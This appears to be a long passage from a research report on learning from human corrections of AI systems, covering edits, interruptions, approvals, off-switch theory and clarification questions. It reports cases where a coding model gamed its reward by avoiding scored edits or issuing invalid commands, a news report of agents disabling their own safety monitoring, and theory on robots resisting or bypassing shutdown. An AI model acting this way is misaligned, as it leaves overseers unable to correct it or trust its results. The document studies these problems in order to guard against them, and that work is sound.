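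Fluent writing seems to discourage edits in other settings too. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers revising scientific abstracts made substantially fewer edits to AI-written ones, mainly because those were easier to read. When they didn't know who had written an abstract, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI-written ones. However, researchers with doctorates edited the AI-written abstracts more. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* notes that other research has found AI-written scientific text short on detail and insight, so fewer edits don't necessarily mean a better abstract.

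Doctors have more at stake, but they vary widely in how much they edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had editing data for 960 notes. Doctors changed 9% of the words in the typical note and left 15% of notes unchanged. Averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. We can't tell whether the doctor at 1.9% received better notes, cared less about wording or checked less carefully. A system that pooled all the doctors' edits would mostly learn the preferences of those who edit heavily.

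Higher stakes seem to make people edit more. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians whose notes faced closer legal and billing scrutiny put more effort into correcting them. Some clinicians used the software only for the sections they trusted. The sections where it performs worst may therefore get few edits, because clinicians don't use it there.

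Studies covered by *For the record* suggest that missing information is especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice that something isn't there. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who used such software, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation it produced, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, but they could judge only the errors they had found.

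### Edits that add what the system could not know

Some edits add information that the system didn't have. A doctor may add a test result that arrived after the software wrote its draft, or something a patient said in the corridor. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 notes that clinicians had edited in a commercial product. They estimate that over 45% contained at least one addition that the software's inputs didn't support.

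When a clinician adds test results that the software never had, the edit correctly shows what the clinician wanted, but it is a bad example to copy, because a model that learns to produce test results it hasn't seen will invent them. The edit distance is also misleading, because it penalises the draft for omitting information the software never had.

Real edited notes are not public, so Jeong and colleagues used partly artificial data to test the effect of training on edited notes. The data came from 5,821 hospital admissions for which a clinician had written a summary. Three small language models each drafted summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the clinician's. After the models trained on the edited versions, their summaries covered more of what clinicians had written, but more of their claims lacked support in the patient's earlier notes. One model's accuracy score fell from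 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to find and undo the unsupported edits before training. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed faithful to the notes. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. They judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits in eight cases. The model trained on filtered edits produced a summary at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine.

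This filter deals with unsupported additions, but it can't supply corrections that nobody made. It also depends on another model's judgement, which matched clinicians' assessments of support in 78% of the edits checked for one of the three models.

### Judging code by what survives

Companies that make programming tools have run into the objection in practice. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first trained its Copilot assistant to get as many suggestions accepted as possible, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves the programmer very little work.

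GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the code, and runs tests to check that the code works. It reports 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. But an early version of the new training rewarded long suggestions too much, and the model padded its code with comments until the company added a penalty.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on whether programmers accept or reject what it shows them. In a simplified account of the method, the model learns to show a suggestion only if programmers are more than 25% likely to accept it.

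The company applies a similar method to Composer, its model for larger programming tasks, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These results come from real programmers, but the gains are small, and both measures could improve without the code becoming more correct.

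The same training also taught Composer to avoid having its work scored. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began asking questions instead of attempting risky edits. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply until the engineers changed the reward. In another case, the engineers discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task.

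Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch, because they are trying to get something done and complain when the model doesn't help. This is a good argument for faults that get in the user's way, but it doesn't cover a security hole that nobody notices for a year. Code can also remain unchanged simply because nobody has read it again.

Tests are a better reply because they can find errors that the user missed. For text, the closest equivalent is to have experts check a random sample of drafts, including those that users left alone. In the medical note example, this could reveal that doctors correct only one wrong dose in five. Counting each correction five times would raise the dangerous note's expected edit distance from 0.2 to 1, which is still below the correct note's 2. The engineer would also have to decide that a wrong dose matters more than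 twice as much as a badly formatted word, because edit distance doesn't measure how much an error matters.

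## Interruptions and approvals in deployed AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, often for minutes at a time. The programmer can stop it partway, refuse to let it run a command, send a message saying what went wrong, or edit its code afterwards. Companies that make coding agents have records of these actions from far more people than have taken part in any robot experiment. The records show when people step in, but they contain much less information about why people do or don't.

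### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

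People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic's suggested explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

If so, the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't mean experienced users are harder to please. New users can refuse a command they dislike when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People who were disappointed with the agent may have quit long before their 750th session, so the experienced users may have been different from the start.

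Measured by turn, people interrupted more often when tasks were more complex. Data on agents that other companies had built with Anthropic's models measure involvement by action instead, and 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Both results can be true because longer tasks contain more actions. Someone who steps in twice during a task of 10 actions and five times during a task of 50 is more involved in the longer task, but their rate of involvement per action is half as high.

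*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, provides an independent check. The sessions come from 589 programmers who agreed to publish their records, and about 16% come from a project of the company that makes the recording tool. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas in Anthropic's data it asked more often than people interrupted it.

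### What a stop leaves open

An interruption shows only when a person stepped in, and the problem could have been the goal, the method, the cost or the timing. An edit is more informative because it shows which lines the person wanted to change and what they put there instead.

Suppose a program misreads dates, one of its tests fails, and a user asks an agent to fix the problem. After four minutes the agent starts rewriting the test file, and the user stops it. The user may want the agent to fix the program instead of the test, or may accept a small change to the test but not a rewrite. They may think four minutes is too long for this fix, or want to save a copy of the file first. Or the agent may have done nothing wrong, and the user has spotted the bug and will fix it by hand. The user's next message can rule out some of these explanations.

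| Next message | What it rules out | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix the program and leave the tests alone." | That only the delay or the timing was wrong | Whether tests are off limits in later tasks too |
| "Just change the date on line 12." | That the user objects to any change to the test | Whether a full rewrite would ever be acceptable |
| "This is taking too long." | That the user was content to keep waiting | Whether they also disliked the rewrite |
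| "OK, carry on." | A lasting objection to the rewrite | Whether they were checking, saving a copy or pressed stop by mistake |
| No message | Nothing | All of the explanations |

Even the first message doesn't show where the agent went wrong. The agent may have misunderstood the bug three minutes before it opened the test file, and the user may have noticed only then. A method like Luo and colleagues', which penalises the step just before an intervention, would penalise opening the file rather than the earlier misunderstanding.

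The message a user sends after interrupting an agent sometimes adds very little. In one session in *SWE-chat*, a user asked for a change to a project's README file, which describes the project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The repetition rules out a change of mind but gives no new information about what the file should say.

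Anthropic used Claude to infer the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical information or a correction. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A further 19% came from people who had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. The agent may have done nothing wrong in those cases, so a system that treated every interruption as a failure could be wrong about roughly one in five.

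The cause of a problem is often unclear even when people explain themselves. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which the developer's messages showed that something had gone wrong, but it could not determine the cause from the conversation in 27% of them. The share was nearly half when the agent had written faulty code or misreported its progress, because the cause often lay in files or program behaviour that the log didn't include. Two people who labelled a sample of the episodes agreed on the causes only 65% of the time.

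### The next message as feedback

Users push back in a follow-up message far more often than they interrupt. In about 46% of prompts in the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that it had failed.

A small language model labelled the messages behind that figure. In a test on 100 messages, it identified pushback with 79% accuracy. If it was equally accurate on pushback and other messages, the true share would be about 43%, but if all its mistakes were false alarms, the share would be only about 25%. The model was also instructed to count a change of requirements as a correction, so some of the pushback came from people whose agent had done what they first asked.

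Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the follow-up messages people send to ordinary chatbots. They labelled user messages in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Nearly all of it was negative, possibly because satisfied people left without replying.

Praise could be misleading too. In data from a website where people compare chatbots, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get harmful answers, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. When Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to produce better training examples, the model trained on them improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

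Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. For each token in a model's reply, they compare its original probability with the probability the same model would give it after seeing the user's next message:

signal = log [P(token given conversation and next message) / P(token given conversation)]

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. If adding the complaint to the model's context lowers the probability of the explanation's first token from 0.6 to 0.1, the signal is ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.8, and training makes that token less likely. Summed over a reply, the signal provably tracks the user's reward function, but only under idealised assumptions about users and models.

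Four models were trained on 14,000 real conversations. One model's score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a general test of helpfulness. Most other scores also rose or stayed about the same, though a smaller model got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

The method doesn't require anyone to decide which messages are complaints, and an irrelevant message should hardly change the probabilities. A natural follow-up request could be harder to handle. If people often ask for a function and then for tests, the model might learn to write the tests without being asked, even for users who want to check the function first. The method also learns nothing from people who never reply, so the researchers had to leave out the roughly 6,000 of the original 20,000 conversations that ended after one answer, whether the person was satisfied or had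 given up.

An agent may take many steps between user messages, so a complaint can be about any of those steps. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats the user's next message as noisy evidence about the steps before it, and combines this evidence with a check on whether the agent completed the task. With simulated users, this improved average performance across nine types of task. Most of the improvement came from telecom tasks, where users gave a lot of feedback, and performance on some others got worse.

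Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours at a time, because users will judge a finished result. That should make it easier to tell whether the user is satisfied, but harder to tell which of several hundred steps they would have changed.

### What an approval means

By default, Claude Code has asked users before running commands or changing files. An approval differs from silence because the agent waits for an answer. Approving takes one click, but a user who refuses may have to work out what the agent should do instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

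According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. The difference fits the effort-limited reading. Checking a plan carefully is worth the effort because one objection can prevent many wrong steps, while a single command is usually harmless. People may also reject a plan they mostly like because they want to add a detail. In *SWE-chat*, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent presented a finished plan, although presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of the agent's actions.

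Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people read them before approving. To test this, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

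The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start, in which case the decline overstates the effect of fatigue. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that people tire of constant requests, but points out that the check still missed 11%.

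Suppose 1% of the commands an agent wants to run are dangerous, and a user refuses 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the safe ones. After an approval, the chance that the command is dangerous is

0.01 × 0.864 / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) = 0.89%

If the user refuses only 5% of dangerous commands, as the testers did late in their sessions, an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.98%. A refusal is more informative because it raises the chance to 4.4%, though most refused commands would still be safe.

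Agents take many actions without asking the user for approval. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits at OpenAI. A sizable minority of users there allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

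Trębacz and colleagues also describe what happens when a second AI agent reviews requests in place of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 9,280 stayed within limits that required no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but the reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex stopped to ask the user after only three of those refusals. The log therefore contains three human decisions instead of 720, although people's preferences haven't changed.

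When people stay silent, they may be delegating. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people usually made most decisions about what to do and left the agent to make most decisions about how to do it. The more people knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction. An expert who doesn't comment on how the agent has organised a program may have no preference and trust the agent's choice.

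### Errors missing from the logs

Logs contain only the errors that people noticed and thought worth mentioning. Suppose an agent ignores 100 instructions and creates 100 security holes, and users object to 80 of the ignored instructions but only five of the holes. An engineer who read the log as a random sample of errors would conclude that ignored instructions were 16 times as common as security holes.

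In Tang and colleagues' data, the most common failure was ignoring a developer's explicit constraints, at 38% of episodes, while faulty code accounted for 18%. They acknowledge that this ranking may partly reflect which errors people complain about, since people tend to object in words when an agent ignores them but can fix a small bug in the code editor without mentioning it.

Corrections also gave little warning of security problems in *SWE-chat*. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved to their projects, an automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. Yet users pushed back about equally often in both cases, and they kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything (65% versus 56%). The scanner is a rough measure, since a third of its findings concerned a single configuration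 practice.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimate how often chatbot users let failures pass. They used Claude to assess 100,000 conversations. It found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. But most of the conversations had only one request and one answer, so the user had sent nothing after the failure. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign was 50%, which is a better estimate of how often people stay silent while still taking part.

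The researchers also had newer models answer 2,000 of the same requests. The models failed less often, and most of their failures still counted as invisible. But these were again single requests, and no user saw the new answers, so the result can't show whether people are now more likely to object.

Entire sessions can also be missing from the data. SWE-chat's recording tool publishes sessions along with the code they produce, so a session may never appear if the user abandons all of the agent's work. The recorded sessions had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

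### Checking the work that nobody corrected

Engineers could give more weight to complaints about errors that users rarely catch, such as wrong doses in medical notes. But if users object to only 5% of security holes, each complaint has to count as 20 holes, so a single extra or missing complaint changes the estimate by 20 holes. If users never noticed security holes, no weighting could account for them, because there would be no complaints to weight.

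The log alone doesn't show how often users catch each kind of error. Researchers can measure this by planting known errors, as in the study of paid testers, but only for the errors they think to plant. Experts who check random samples can find errors that nobody expected, though they miss some too. Such checks would also help with edited drafts.

Comparing people who chose different settings is less reliable. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, and the safety systems may flag different kinds of session under each setting. To measure the effect of the setting, Anthropic would have to assign it at random and review a random sample of sessions from each group, flagged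 or not.

A similar experiment could show how often users stay silent because objecting takes effort. A company could give some users a single button for "this is wrong, try again" and require others to type an explanation. If users with the button objected to many more small faults, the effort of explaining had been deterring people. Users more likely hadn't noticed or didn't mind the faults that still drew no objection. To tell these apart, the company could choose silent turns at random and ask users straight afterwards whether they had read the result, although people who expect the question may start to read more carefully.

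## When to obey, generalise or ask after a correction

When a user stops a coding agent that has begun to rewrite a test file, the oversight system must decide what the agent should do immediately and what it should do differently in later tasks. The stop is a clear instruction to halt, but it is weak evidence of what the user will want later. The agent can halt without knowing why the user objected, and the system can leave open whether the agent may edit tests in future tasks.

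### Why an uncertain system gains from an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much the person would value a particular action. The robot can switch itself off, act without giving the person a chance to object, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being switched off is worth 0.

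Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice will approve 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

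If the value lies between −10 and 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the assistant still gains by asking, but only by 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than acting if the person always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad.

The gain shrinks if Alice makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, however much is at stake. When she is wrong, she rejects the good bookings and approves the bad ones, which contribute 0.4 × −20 = −8 in the first case. Asking is then worth

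18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε

Asking is better than booking at once only if she is wrong less than 31% of the time. In the second case, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so it is better only if she is wrong less than 1.2% of the time. A confident assistant could therefore have reason to bypass someone who is right 98% of the time. Neth points out that a noisy channel can have the same effect as her errors, for example if the software sometimes mishears "no" as "yes".

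Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a more forgiving kind of error. Their person chooses noisily rationally, and so errs mostly when little is at stake. Alice could then be wrong about 8% of the time in the second case before asking stopped being worthwhile. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(override)

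The slope is how quickly the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and an override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if overrides happened at random. It dominates when the robot is confident and the person is unreliable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

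In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what people wanted. When it was more uncertain than that, it had more reason to wait but was less useful, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### When answers take effort or the person knows too little

The theorem assumes that answering takes the person no effort. If reading and answering the request lowered Alice's utility by more than 0.5, the confident assistant should book without asking. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) regard some behaviour of this kind as desirable, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless.

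Freedman and Gleave also consider a game that lasts 100 rounds. If the person switches the robot off in the first round, the robot learns that its proposal was bad, but it could still propose something better in the next 99, so it has a reason to skip a turn instead of shutting down. They fix this by adding a "wait" command, which rejects the proposal without ending the game. Separate commands would also help the robot infer what the person wants, because a single stop button doesn't distinguish "not like that" from "stop working on this".

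A person who reasons perfectly can still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code is written for either an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which one the computer has. Running the right code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, which is worth −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, which is worth −1.

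If the assistant always waits and the user can't see which code it has, the user should approve only on the new system, for an average of 1. The pair do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code. But if the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, and they would average 2. A request for approval should therefore include whatever the user needs to judge it. Garber and colleagues warn that partial communication can make the best assistant defer less often in some games.

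### Obeying every order or inferring the goal

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who gives a robot an order at every step and sometimes gives the wrong one. One robot always obeys. Another uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's reward function, then takes the action that scores best under that estimate. With a correct model and the best possible estimate, the second robot does at least as well on average at every step, because it can infer what the person is trying to achieve from many orders even if some are mistakes. The two robots are equivalent only if the person never errs.

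The robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes people make, the longer the robot takes to learn their goals, but the more it eventually gains. Similarly, if a person cuts a correction short to save effort, a robot that knew how much they minded effort could move the cup the rest of the way to where they wanted it.

The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked such features obeyed less often than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed.

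A missing feature can lead a robot to disobey. Suppose a delivery robot scores three routes only by time and energy. The routes take 1, 2 and 3 minutes and use 1, 2 and 3 units of energy, so no weights on time and energy make the middle route better than both of the others. If the user orders the middle route because the fastest one passes a sleeping baby, the robot will choose a different one.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot estimates the weights that make the person's orders most probable. If its model is adequate, almost any single order should be the best action under some set of weights, so the robot should agree with nearly every order when it considers that order alone. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and counts how many it agrees with. If it disagrees with many of them, it keeps obeying. In simulations,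 this improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

The test is harder to apply to corrections, because supervisors don't give an order at every step. Ten corrections may take weeks to collect, and a missing feature that matters only a little might never show up in them.

### Why a stop has to work anyway

A system may be unable to detect that its inference is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates this with a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot score the −50 outcome as 54. So in 5% of cases, the robot takes a disastrous action whatever the person says. These cases lower the average score by 2.5, which is more than the rest of the game can add.

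A stop command doesn't help if the robot treats it only as evidence, because the robot still calculates that carrying on is worth 54. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can order the safe action and stop the robot if it does anything else. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

Hard-coding also fails if the robot can avoid situations where the person can stop it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for stopping, but a large reward gives it a reason to switch itself off. If the reward for stopping exactly equals the reward for carrying on, any small benefit from avoiding the button will make the robot avoid it.

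Carey argues that people need a shutdown button for cases in which every other assurance has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, such as one small, verified module, and not on the whole reward function being right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward score can satisfy a standard set of five requirements for accepting shutdown and correction across all the problems it considers. It proposes separate safety objectives that always take priority over the task.

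The work on inference and shutdown is compatible if each is applied to different decisions. The following design advice is an inference from these models, and the papers do not test it on deployed systems. A stop should take effect immediately, through software that does not use any estimate of the user's goal. The system can then use that estimate to help decide what to propose next. To prevent a toddler from stopping the car, it is better to restrict who can press the button than to let the car judge each press.

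Engineers also have to define a safe way to stop each task. An arm holding a cup of hot coffee should stay still and not go limp, and an agent halfway through moving files should keep both copies. When a correction shows what the person wants, as a push does, the robot can leave the cup where they put it and offer to move it further, since saying yes takes less effort than a second push.

### This case, a rule or a question

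Suppose the user who stopped the agent writes, "Fix the program and leave the tests alone." The user may want the agent to leave alone only this test, all existing tests, or every file they haven't named. The table gives invented figures for how many minutes of the user's time each response would take up over the next ten tasks. The percentages are the probabilities the system assigns to each meaning after reading the message.

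| Response | Only this test (50%) | All existing tests (40%) | All unnamed files (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect this test | 0 | 20 | 40 | 12 |
| Protect all existing tests | 5 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Protect all unnamed files | 30 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Ask the user | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Asking has the lowest expected time loss here. If the user is in a meeting and the interruption would set them back more than 5 minutes, the system should adopt the rule about tests without asking. It should also do so if only two similar tasks are coming up, because the expected loss from the rule falls to 1 minute while asking still takes 3.

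A narrow update is best when the correction is specific. If the user had written "leave this test alone", the probabilities might be 90%, 8% and 2%. Protecting only this test would then lose the user 2.4 minutes on average, less than asking would.

These figures assume that the user reads the question. If 40% of answers were careless clicks, and the system could recognise them and fall back on the rule about tests, asking would take 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 minutes on average. That is no better than adopting the rule straight away, and asking would be worse if the system mistook careless answers for real ones.

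*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that automates this kind of comparison. REVOIR keeps several guesses about what the user wants. It simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each guess and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is higher than the expected value of acting now. The value of acting now can include what the system would learn if the user corrected it.

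In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences when it could draw on examples of other users. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a question-answering test with a small language model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers afterwards, while all the other methods needed more.

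Relying on later corrections makes sense only for errors that people catch. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of being wrong. An error takes 1 minute to correct straight away but loses the user 20 minutes if nobody notices it, and a question takes 3 minutes. If the user catches every error, acting without asking loses 0.3 minutes on average, so the agent shouldn't ask. If the user catches half, acting loses 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20) = 3.15 minutes on average, so asking is slightly better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR can cope with an inaccurate model of the user, but they have not yet tested it with real people.

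Other research supports asking selectively, though it offers less guidance on how to select. Dong, Hu and colleagues (*Value of Information*, 2026) also weigh the benefit of a question against the user's mental effort. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and booking flights, their method matched or beat the best rules they had tuned by hand.

Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, had a simulated robot ask for help only when its learning stalled or got worse. It learned to pick up a cube every time, with about half as many requests as a robot that was always allowed to ask. But a robot that asked at random times did equally well with slightly fewer requests. The researchers think this happened because the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time.

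AI agents may ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites research in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them, and in which language models' tendency to ask too few questions got worse as conversations grew longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning models asked for less clarification when given more reasoning effort. The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect of an interruption on people's work depended on when it came. A question about a general rule can usually wait until the current task is finished, unless the agent is about to do something it can't undo.

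### Extra limits and extra permissions

A system can generalise a correction into a limit on what it does or a permission to do more. Wrongly inferring a limit usually has different consequences from wrongly inferring a permission. A system that wrongly concludes that tests are off limits leaves some work undone, while one that wrongly concludes it may delete old files could destroy something the user needs.

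Suppose acting on an inferred permission saves the user 1 minute if the inference is right and wastes 50 if it is wrong. The agent should act only if the chance that the inference is right exceeds 50/51, or about 98%.

Users are also more likely to discover an unnecessary limit than an unwanted action, because they can see that the agent hasn't done what they asked. An unwanted action may leave no visible sign, and if the system takes the user's silence as approval, it becomes more confident in a permission the user never gave. Routine approvals are weak evidence too, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

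ABC News reports that OpenAI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Extra limits can do harm. An agent that turned every correction into a permanent rule would gradually become useless, and a medical assistant that stopped mentioning drug interactions after one complaint could endanger a patient. Some instructions also limit one thing while permitting another. "Stop asking me about tests" limits the agent's questions, but the agent could also read it as permission to change tests without asking.

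A reasonable policy is to let a single correction create a provisional limit but never a new permission. This is again inferred from the consequences of each choice, and these studies did not test it. Permissions would come from explicit statements, cover only the actions and tasks those statements mention, and expire when the task ends. The system could show users the limits it has inferred and let them delete any that are wrong, which would make overgeneralising easier to correct. The policy would also lead to more questions, so it suits agents that can do serious damage better than it suits a program that suggests wording for emails.

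### If few corrections count as success

If developers reward a system for receiving few corrections, it can succeed by getting better, which is what they hope for, but also by making its errors less visible, as with edits, or by making corrections harder.

The worked model of a person moving a robot shows how large the effect could be. If the fixed effort of stepping in rises from 2 to 8, perhaps because the stop button is moved behind two menus, the largest error the person ignores doubles from 1.33 to 2.67 units. When errors are spread evenly between 0 and 4 units, the share worth correcting falls from two-thirds to one-third. Corrections halve even though the robot has not improved. Halving the share of errors that people notice would also halve corrections.

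Garber and colleagues cite theoretical work on both ways of hiding errors. In one study, training on feedback from people who saw only part of what happened led to work that looked good but had hidden flaws. In another, an AI system had a reason to interfere with what people could observe, even though it shared their goals. Cursor's coding model, Composer, similarly learned to avoid being scored. Training can favour such behaviour without anyone intending it, though these cases don't show that deployed systems deliberately obstruct corrections.

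A system's score can reasonably include the effort that corrections take. REVOIR subtracts the user's effort from the value of the result, and Muraleedharan and Anamika subtract a small penalty for each request for help. Both also score the result separately from how much help the system needed. The danger is in treating a lack of corrections as the main evidence that the result was good, because hiding a fault then raises the score both by reducing the user's effort and by making the result look better.

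*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a reward that avoids part of this problem. It can add a bonus or a penalty depending on whether a request is ambiguous and whether the model asks about it, but it gives no bonus merely for staying silent when a request is clear. The reward for the answer is separate. The same principle could apply to corrections, so that a system would not be rewarded merely because nobody had stopped it.

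Another option is to remove the system's incentive to avoid interruptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Orseau and Armstrong, who showed that some learning methods can find the best behaviour for their reward function as if they had never been interrupted, provided interruptions are not too frequent. This keeps the system from learning to avoid the stop button, but it also discards what an interruption reveals about the person's goal. A compromise would be to keep interruptions out of the reward and use them only to update a separate estimate of what the person wants.

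Developers who try this would still need to watch for the system obstructing corrections. It would make sense to keep the system from changing its stop button, logs or requests for approval, and to measure how long users take to find and correct an error. If users make fewer corrections while independent checks find as many errors as before, either the system has become harder to correct or users have stopped looking for errors.
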